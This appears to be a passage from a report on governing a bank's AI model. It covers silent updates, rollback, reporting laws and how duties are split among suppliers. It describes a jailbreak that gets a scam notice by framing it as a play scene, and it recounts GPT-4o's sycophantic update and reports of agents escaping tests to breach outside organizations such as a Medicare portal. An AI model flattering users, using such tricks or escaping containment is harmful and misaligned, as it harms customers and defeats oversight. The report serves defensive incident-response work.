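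Changes that the supplier makes without telling anyone are the hardest to catch. The model's name may stay the same, and the bank has no model file whose hash it can check. The bank can send the model the same 200 test questions every night and count the failures. Suppose the assistant normally fails 4% of them, or eight a night, and the bank sets an alarm for 16 or more failures. If failures are independent, the bank will get two or three false alarms a year. An update that doubled the failure rate would have a slightly better than even chance of setting off the alarm on any given night.

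After an alarm, the team should repeat the questions, ask the supplier what changed and treat the assistant as a new release until it passes the full tests. In the meantime, the bank can switch off the riskiest tools. A contract that lets the bank stay on a specific version helps only until the supplier stops offering it.

### Patching, rollback, withdrawal and retirement

The bank can change or end a release in four ways:

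- **Patching** corrects a fault by changing part of a release that stays in use.
- **Rollback** puts an earlier, tested combination back into service.
- **Withdrawal** stops customers from using a release or one of its functions, often until the team has repaired it.
- **Retirement** ends a release permanently and on a planned date. The bank revokes its credentials and deletes data it no longer needs, but keeps the version record and test results in case a customer later disputes an answer.

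Rolling back to an old release may undo a recent security fix or restore tools that cannot read records the new release created. The supplier may also have retired the model that the old release used. The bank should practise a rollback before it needs one.

When ordinary software charges the wrong fee, a programmer can often find the faulty line, correct it and test the result. A model's tendency to flatter customers can't be corrected this way because it is spread through the model's weights and may also depend on the prompt. Further training can reduce the flattery but may also make the model blunt with distressed customers. Developers can add an instruction to the prompt without changing the weights, but the model may not always follow it.

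### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) later gave a longer account. The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

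The model did well on most tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the model based on the trial. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had started to reward. A model trained to please users would get good ratings, so the trial was a poor way to detect sycophancy.

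| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday, April 24 | Began releasing the update |
| Friday, April 25 | Finished the release |
| Sunday, April 27 | Concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable, and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday, April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |

OpenAI changed the prompt about three days after the release began and finished the rollback about two days after that. It says the new prompt removed much of the harm quickly but gives no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how well it worked. The rollback took a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid creating new problems.

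OpenAI then committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability or personality, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the trial results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks and planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had said little about this one because it expected the effect to be small.

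Willison (2025) had criticized the first statement as thin but compared the second to a good report on a service outage. The second statement is unusually frank for a company describing its own mistake. It supports testing all the changes together, since separate tests of each change had found nothing wrong.

### A flaw reported on a Friday

Suppose a security researcher writes to the bank at four o'clock on a Friday to report that its assistant refuses to write a false notice about a suspended card, but will write one when asked for a scene in a play where a character reads the notice aloud.

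The team first repeats her request on the exact release in the version record, and it works in 14 of 20 attempts. They then search the logs for similar requests and find three accounts to investigate. They have five possible responses, listed roughly from the quickest and least disruptive to the slowest, with illustrative times.

| Response | Time needed | What it can fix | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
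| Filter rule | An hour | Requests worded much like the reported one | Blocks some harmless requests, and attackers can reword theirs |
| Prompt change | A few hours, with tests | A wider range of wordings, if the model follows the instruction | May change unrelated answers |
| Access restriction | Minutes to hours | Every request that needs the restricted function | Takes the function away from honest customers |
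| Rollback | Up to a day | A flaw that the latest release introduced | Removes recent improvements and may bring back old faults |
| Retraining | Weeks | The underlying tendency, at least in part | May weaken other behaviour, so every test has to be repeated |

By eight o'clock, the team has added a filter rule and an instruction in the prompt. They test 20 new wordings, and three still work. At that rate, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. The team therefore withdraws letter writing for the weekend, but customers can still ask about fees and freeze their cards.

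On Saturday, the team finds the same weakness in the previous release, which used the same supplier's model, so a rollback would not help. They report the flaw to the supplier, the only company that can retrain the base model. On Monday, they add some of the new wordings to the regression tests and keep others for a final check. They also set a date to review the filter rule, because emergency rules otherwise accumulate until nobody knows which are safe to remove.

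A more dangerous flaw would call for a different order. If the researcher had found a way to freeze other customers' cards, the team should have disabled that tool first.

Somebody must have the authority to make these decisions outside working hours. In CoSAI's example division of work, the incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, engineers carry it out and the legal team is consulted. The bank should let the commander act before the lawyers reply, since losing the letter-writing model for a weekend unnecessarily costs much less than a successful fraud.

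### Reporting flaws, and what counts as one

The researcher could help only because she knew where to write and did not fear a lawsuit. Companies usually cover both points in a vulnerability disclosure policy. According to Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), such a policy should define which tests the company permits, what conduct it forbids, where to send reports, what legal protection researchers receive and when they may publish. The article also advises against reflexive legal threats, which can deter honest reports.

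That advice concerns flaws in ordinary systems, so the bank would need to adapt it for the assistant. In its policy, the bank should ask researchers for the full conversation, the date and the number of attempts, since one success may be hard to repeat. It should also permit tests that trick the assistant into giving forbidden answers, but only from the researcher's own account.

The timing of publication is harder to settle. With ordinary software, researchers often wait to publish until a repair is available. But a trick that works on the bank's assistant may also work on other companies' products, which a filter at the bank does not protect. The bank and the researcher should therefore agree on how long to give the supplier to respond before they publish. If the trick still works elsewhere at that point, they should describe the type of weakness but leave out the exact wording.

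People also disagree about which flaws are vulnerabilities. CoSAI lists jailbreaking as a security incident. In slides from a May 2026 workshop, NIST proposes a narrower test that counts something as a cybersecurity incident only if somebody compromises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. NIST classes using a model to help with a crime as misuse. The Friday flaw could fit either category, depending on whether "integrity" includes the assistant's refusal to write scam letters.

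Whether a company labels a flaw a vulnerability or an accident affects who handles the report and how much the company shares about it. McGregor (2026), in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, observes that companies work together to make their products more secure, but that product liability makes records of accidents politically difficult. A company might therefore call a flaw a vulnerability to get help from others, or avoid recording it as an accident because the record could be used in court.

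McGregor also points out that a vulnerability is not an event, which is why his database collects "incidents". The bank's assistant has a vulnerability because it will write the notice inside a play, and an incident occurs when a criminal uses that trick against a pensioner. For its disclosure policy, the bank could define a vulnerability as any repeatable way to make the assistant break one of its written rules. That would include the Friday flaw but exclude a single wrong fee, which belongs with ordinary errors.

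### Incidents without a breach

Traditional incident response assumes that someone has attacked a system, so responders find the intruder, shut them out, repair the damage and restore the service. The GPT-4o update harmed users without an intruder, and restoring the approved software would not have helped because that software had caused the harm. NIST lists sycophancy that encourages delusions or self-harm as a malfunction, in the same group of incidents as misuse.

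NIST's main guide for incident responders is SP 800-61. Nelson traces it to a 1991 publication, with the first edition under the current number in 2004. Revision 3, from 2025, organizes its advice around the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, all of which NIST considers vital to incident response. It still covers only cybersecurity incidents, and only the possible second part of NIST's planned revision would cover misuse and malfunction.

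The plan appears in NIST IR 8621 (2026), a report on the May workshop of more than 400 participants. The report warns that traditional response procedures "may fracture or be incomplete when applied to SI", as MeriTalk quotes it. Participants also worried that automated attacks and failing agents could move faster than people can respond.

ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes several practical difficulties. Ordinary security tools monitor networks, machines and logins, and may miss a prompt injection or a change in a model's behaviour. Disconnecting one machine may not stop an agent that can still use other services. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident, because a model can give different answers to the same request.

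For the bank, these findings suggest three changes to its response plan. The plan should include complaints as a way to detect incidents, since cruel advice to a grieving customer doesn't trigger a security alarm. To contain an agent, responders should stop the program and also revoke its credentials everywhere. They should also save the conversation, tool calls and version record immediately, then repeat the request many times to estimate how often the fault occurs.

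CoSAI provides a more detailed plan that runs from preparation and detection through containment and recovery to a review that doesn't assign blame. Containment can include switching off tools, returning to an earlier model, limiting the number of requests or having a person check answers. The team tests the model's performance and safety again before returning it to service.

The CoSAI framework lists harmful outputs, bias and misuse among its types of incident, but its six sample playbooks all cover attacks, such as poisoned data and prompt injection. A bank that adopted only those playbooks would have no instructions for dealing with an assistant that harmed customers without being attacked. The bank should also write a playbook for that case, using CoSAI's headings: how to detect the incident, judge its severity, contain it, recover and tell the people affected.

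### Legal deadlines for reporting

California and New York also require frontier developers to report some AI incidents to the government by set deadlines. California defines frontier developers as companies that train a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The bank is far below that threshold, but its supplier may not be. New York's rules are in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), part of the state's RAISE Act.

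| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred, or after learning enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Normal report goes to | The Office of Emergency Services | The state office responsible for the law |
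| Urgent report goes to | An appropriate authority, such as the police | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| First annual public summary due | From January 1, 2027 | From January 1, 2028 |

The New York rules take effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repealed and replaced the text of the state's original law, so summaries of that law may be out of date.

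The two normal deadlines differ in length and in when they start. If a developer has strong evidence of an incident on March 1 but doesn't confirm it until March 20, its New York deadline would be March 4. In California, the developer might argue that it discovered the incident only on March 20, making its deadline April 4. New York's wording gives developers less reason to delay confirming an incident. Both states let developers amend a report if they learn more later.

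California's deadline applies to only four kinds of event:

- Someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes harm. The law defines such risks as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
- A developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury.
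- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The definition is narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights would not meet the first condition unless somebody was hurt. The GPT-4o update, as OpenAI described it, would meet none of the four conditions.

In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Draft guidelines from the European Commission (2025) distinguish this duty from the one for high-risk systems. Providers can follow the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which covers incident reports in the ninth commitment of its safety and security chapter. The code sets specific timelines, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*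 (2025). A signatory must file a report if it reasonably suspects that a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

A company may hesitate to report an incident that could expose it to punishment. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, although act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. The Commission also wants providers to keep records continuously, because by the time they learn of an incident, evidence of what led to it is often lost.

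### The Medicare portal and the cost of late notice

Affected organizations can lose evidence in the same way. In 2026, an OpenAI agent reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance payments. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga.

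The article compares that delay with the 90 days that organizations typically keep logs. An organization that deleted logs after 90 days would have had six days left to save its records of the breach. Records from more than six days before the breach, which might show an agent testing the portal, would already be gone. The article does not say how long Services Australia kept its logs, so the agency may have lost more or fewer records.

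The same article also reports that Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May, which is longer than 90 days. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. The author's company has an interest in the subject, but the point about logs depends only on the dates.

The state deadlines might not have helped Services Australia. They start when a developer discovers or reasonably suspects an incident, so they don't limit how long noticing one can take. California's definition would probably exclude a break-in that injured nobody, unless the model had also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. Even a report that met the deadline would have gone to a state office, not to the agency whose portal the agent had entered. The voluntary practices of October 2026 do include notifying affected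 parties.

The bank could be in the same position as Services Australia, since a developer's test agent might break into its systems even if it had never bought that developer's model. It should keep login and access records for at least a year, where privacy rules allow, and publish a security contact address that someone checks at weekends. Its contracts can require suppliers to report incidents promptly, including suspected ones, so that the bank can save its logs while the supplier is still investigating.

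## How duties are divided among producers, integrators and buyers

A company can only be responsible for a control it can carry out. Booth and colleagues expect model producers, system producers and acquirers to share the work, and leave them to agree on who does what.

Suppose a credit union buys the bank's finished assistant for its members. The company that trained the model is the model producer, the bank is the system producer and the credit union is the acquirer. The bank could have built the assistant in any of three ways, and what each party can do depends on which one it chose.

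| Control | Calling a hosted model | Fine-tuning a hosted model | Running an open-weight model | Evidence the others can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the training data | Model producer | Model producer for the base model, system producer for its own examples | Model producer before publication, system producer for its own examples | A list of sources with the gaps marked |
| Protect the weights | Model producer | Model producer | System producer, for any version it has fine-tuned | The result of an outside team's attempt to steal them |
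| Test dangerous capabilities | Model producer | Model producer | Model producer before publication, system producer afterwards | A report that names the version and says whether safeguards were on |
| Test the assistant | System producer, acquirer | System producer, acquirer | System producer, acquirer | Test cases, pass criteria and results |
| Limit tools and records | System producer, acquirer | System producer, acquirer | System producer, acquirer | A list of permissions and a log of refused requests |
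| Monitor for misuse | All three, each seeing a different part | All three, each seeing a different part | System producer, acquirer | Numbers of alerts, and results of staged misuse |
| Repair the model | Model producer | Model producer, or system producer if its own examples caused the fault | System producer | Test results from before and after the repair |
| Withdraw the assistant | All three | All three | System producer, acquirer | The time taken in the last drill |

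A bank that runs an open-weight model takes on most of the work itself. It can remove the model's refusals and measure its dangerous capabilities, which it couldn't do with a rented model, but it may not have anyone who knows how to run such a test.

### Gaps that nobody fills by default

The clearest gap is in misuse monitoring of a self-hosted model. The model producer can't see how the model is used after the download. The bank runs the servers, but its staff might check the logs only for faults and break-ins. The credit union may assume that the product includes misuse monitoring. All three could then miss a member who uses the assistant to write scam letters.

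With a hosted model, only the credit union knows which member was logged in. If the bank attaches a random code to each request, as it might for its own customers, the credit union has to supply the codes for its members. Without those codes, the supplier can report only that someone at the credit union is misusing the model.

Updates create another gap. When the supplier changes the model, the bank retests the assistant with its own fee list, but the credit union has different fees and documents. Nobody tests the changed model with those unless the credit union does it or pays the bank to.

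Repairs to open-weight models can also be left undone when no party is clearly responsible for them. A producer that discovers a flaw may publish a better version, but it can't install that version on the bank's servers and may not know that the bank uses the model.

### Assigning the gaps by contract

Booth and colleagues suggest an agreement that names the party responsible for each practice and task, and states how each party will attest that it has done its part. For the credit union, such an agreement might include these terms, with illustrative times:

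| Gap | What the contract requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of a self-hosted assistant | The bank reviews flagged conversations within one working day, and the credit union identifies the member | Monthly figures, and two staged tests a year |
| Updates that nobody has tested with the credit union's documents | The bank gives 14 days' notice and keeps the old version running until the credit union has finished its tests | Dated results from both |
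| A flaw in the open weights | The bank follows the producer's notices, and repairs the flaw or restricts the assistant within five days | The notice, the decision and the test results |
| One member's misuse of a hosted model | The supplier reports the member's code before suspending the whole account, unless there is immediate danger | The report and the time of the block |

The credit union can check whether the bank kept to terms like these, but it would struggle to check a general promise to follow SP 800-218A.

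Contracts have limits, though. The credit union can probably negotiate with the bank, but neither may be able to change a large AI company's standard terms. An open-weight model usually comes with a licence but no service agreement, so there may be no one to agree to the clause about repairs. A contract also can't give a party information it doesn't have. A supplier that keeps no record of conversations can't investigate last month's misuse, even if it promised to.

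Some legal duties also require more than contract terms. Since December 2, 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers a general-purpose tool if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the tool lacks adequate safeguards. Adequate safeguards include refusal training, output filters and abuse detection. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or hears about. The law firm thinks a provider would struggle to show that contract terms alone are adequate. The ban is narrow, but it legally requires misuse controls that NIST only recommends.

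### EU duties for companies that provide models

The EU AI Act uses different names for the roles. Roughly, a model producer is the provider of a general-purpose AI model, a system producer is the provider of an AI system, and an acquirer is a deployer.

Since August 2, 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The European Commission explains that providers must also give information to companies that build the model into their own systems. If the bank offers its assistant in the EU, it therefore has a legal basis for asking about the model's capabilities and limits, even if its contract doesn't mention them.

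The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, meaning models so capable that they could cause harm on a large scale. Article 55 of the *EU AI Act* requires their providers to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it fail or cause harm;
- assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it;
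- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Training compute is a first test of which models belong in this group, and the threshold is 10^25 operations. Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V* quotes a recital, part of the Act's explanatory text, that counts pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total. An open licence removes some documentation duties for less capable models but doesn't exempt a model with systemic risk, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

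Providers can show they meet these duties by following the EU's voluntary code of practice. Its Safety and Security chapter, written for the most advanced models, has ten commitments. Signatories write a framework for managing systemic risk, identify and analyse the risks of each model, and decide whether those risks are acceptable. They add safeguards and security measures, assign responsibility within the company, and send the AI Office a report on the model. Arab48 lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. A provider that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in another way.

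The bank has lighter duties when it builds a system on somebody else's model. Since August 2, 2026, it has had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system. The Digital Omnibus amendment has postponed the heavier rules for high-risk systems. If the bank later used the assistant to assess customers' creditworthiness, those rules would apply from December 2, 2027.

### When fine-tuning makes the bank a provider

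A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. Commission guidelines quoted by PYMNTS limit this to changes that significantly alter the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The guidelines treat a modification as an indication of such a change if it takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The bank is far below that threshold. If it trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 5,000 staff replies of 500 tokens each, with three passes through the data, the model processes 7.5 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this would take about 3.6 × 10^17 operations. The lowest threshold in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* is a third of 10^23 operations, about 90,000 times as much.

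A company that crosses the threshold usually has to document only its own modification, including the data and computing power it added. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the company takes on all the systemic-risk duties and must notify the Commission.

Computing power is a poor guide to misuse risk, because fine-tuning on the ten examples that removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards would fall far below any compute threshold. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) describes the one-third figure as only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could still treat a small modification as significant. It should do so when fine-tuning removes the safeguards of a highly capable model.

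### The Commission's powers and the exemption for research

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on other companies' models. A system producer can use the last channel if its supplier withholds required information.

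More than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, received these requests. The evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each company questioned, so it can probably examine only a few models closely.

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers doubt the EU AI Act covers the summer's incidents, in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of tests and into other organizations. They doubt it because the agents escaped during testing, and Article 2(8), which Apollo Research quotes, excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service.

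A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* offered a compromise in which the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but will apply them if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On this reading, a company could have weak containment for months and break the Act only when an agent escapes. That gives companies a reason to contain their agents, but gives the Commission little chance to step in before an escape.

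Apollo Research says a case can be made that the Act applies once a company deploys a system internally, even if no customer can use it, though no court has settled the question. Under this reading, the Act could cover a model that employees use for everyday work, but a model used only for scientific research would remain exempt.

On November 6 the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred and which had taken place in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources,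 that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### State laws and federal software rules

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to frontier developers, so in this example they bind the supplier but not the bank or the credit union. SB 53 requires large developers to report incidents, publish a report on each new or substantially modified model, and publish a framework that describes how they assess catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and secure unreleased weights. SB 53 also protects employees who report serious dangers, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York will require a similar framework from large developers starting in 2027.

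The bank can use these published frameworks as evidence when it chooses a supplier. They are more reliable than marketing material because the developer faces a penalty for false statements. But the bank will learn little from them about ordinary fraud, because the laws mainly cover catastrophes.

Federal purchasing rules once gave the SSDF some legal force. *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate* explains that a 2022 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) required agencies to obtain statements from software producers that they followed certain SSDF practices. Producers assessed their own compliance. The government published its standard form for these statements in March 2024, four months before SP 800-218A added tasks for training data and weights, so the form could not have covered those tasks.

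OMB withdrew the requirement in early 2026 through memorandum M-26-05. Its director, Russell Vought, called the old process "unproven and burdensome", according to MeriTalk's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Requirements*. Agencies may still use the form. They must also keep inventories of their software and hardware, and should check suppliers' security based on a risk assessment, according to Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026).

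A common form let a supplier answer every agency in the same way, though Vought's objection to the paperwork had some merit, since a signed form doesn't show that anyone protected the model's weights. Under the new policy, one agency may demand an outside test while another accepts a short questionnaire, so a company that sells to several agencies has to ask each one what evidence it requires.

### The White House accord

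On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, and prevents them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
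2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator examines them too.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives the reports.

The accord covers training as well as release, which is where OpenAI's controls failed in July. But it is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different difficulty. The signatories plan to meet regularly to develop shared standards. Until those standards exist, a buyer should ask what the auditor tested and who chose the tests.

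### Where the rules fall in a model's life

Batzolis and colleagues examined how existing rules are spread across the lifecycle of a language model. They divided the lifecycle into 32 stages: six for data, nine for building the model, five for distribution and 12 for the application. They started a new stage wherever the possible attackers, the exposed material or the means of access changed.

Thirteen of the 32 stages are activities that earlier frameworks merged with others or left out. Alignment, for example, is separate from other fine-tuning because people who rank answers can poison it, while people who write example answers can poison ordinary fine-tuning. Decommissioning has its own stage because old keys may still work and an attacker may claim the name of a retired model. An organization that finds 32 stages too many can begin with the four layers and the points where responsibility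 passes between them.

At the last of those points, the provider hands a model to the company that will deploy it. Batzolis and colleagues note that the deployer becomes accountable for oversight and logging but usually can't see the decisions made during development. The credit union is in this position, two companies away from the people who chose the training data.

They then placed provisions from the EU AI Act, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard, along the same line. They classed each provision by whether it shapes decisions, such as which data to use, or produces evidence, such as logs and reports. Ten of the 11 provisions on data and model building shape decisions, and all 22 later provisions produce evidence. They conclude that a company could meet every later requirement even if its choices at the start were unverified.

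The split is less clear than it looks from the numbers. Batzolis and colleagues call their mapping interpretive and accept that other analysts might classify some provisions differently, though they expect the main pattern to remain. Some of their labels are debatable, such as classing the Act's article on human oversight as producing evidence, since requiring that a person be able to oversee a system also affects how engineers design it. They also describe the Act's duties for general-purpose models as evidence-producing, but two of those duties are among the 11 early provisions, and they count only one of the 11 as evidence-producing.

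The paper's claim that enforcement "is absent" during data and model building is too strong. Its own table puts Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development, in the model-building layer. Recital 114, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls for evaluations "in particular prior to" a model's first release. The Commission has asked providers about these duties and can fine those that neglect them.

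The claim holds in a weaker form, in that enforcement at this stage exists but covers few models and usually comes late. Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk, the research exclusion limits what the Commission can do before release, and nobody outside the company has to approve a dataset before training begins. This enforcement doesn't cover the bank's fine-tuning at all, so only the credit union's contract obliges anyone to check those 5,000 staff replies.

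### How many organizations apply these controls

None of these laws, guidelines and agreements has produced a public count of how many organizations apply the controls. NIST doesn't require users of SP 800-218A to report what they do, and Batzolis and colleagues studied documents rather than companies. The federal attestation forms would have been weak evidence even if OMB had kept them, because producers reported on their own practices.

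The best material is probably the answers that more than 30 companies gave to the Commission's August requests. The Commission has not named those companies, so outsiders can't use the answers to work out how common any control is. Even a full set of answers would cover model producers but not system producers and acquirers, which are far more numerous.

A useful survey would ask for evidence of misuse monitoring, such as how many accounts a company investigated last quarter and how many staged attacks its monitors caught. The answers would show whether the control operates, whereas almost every company would say yes if asked only whether it monitors for misuse. Buyers could also include these two questions in a contract and ask to see the records behind the answers.
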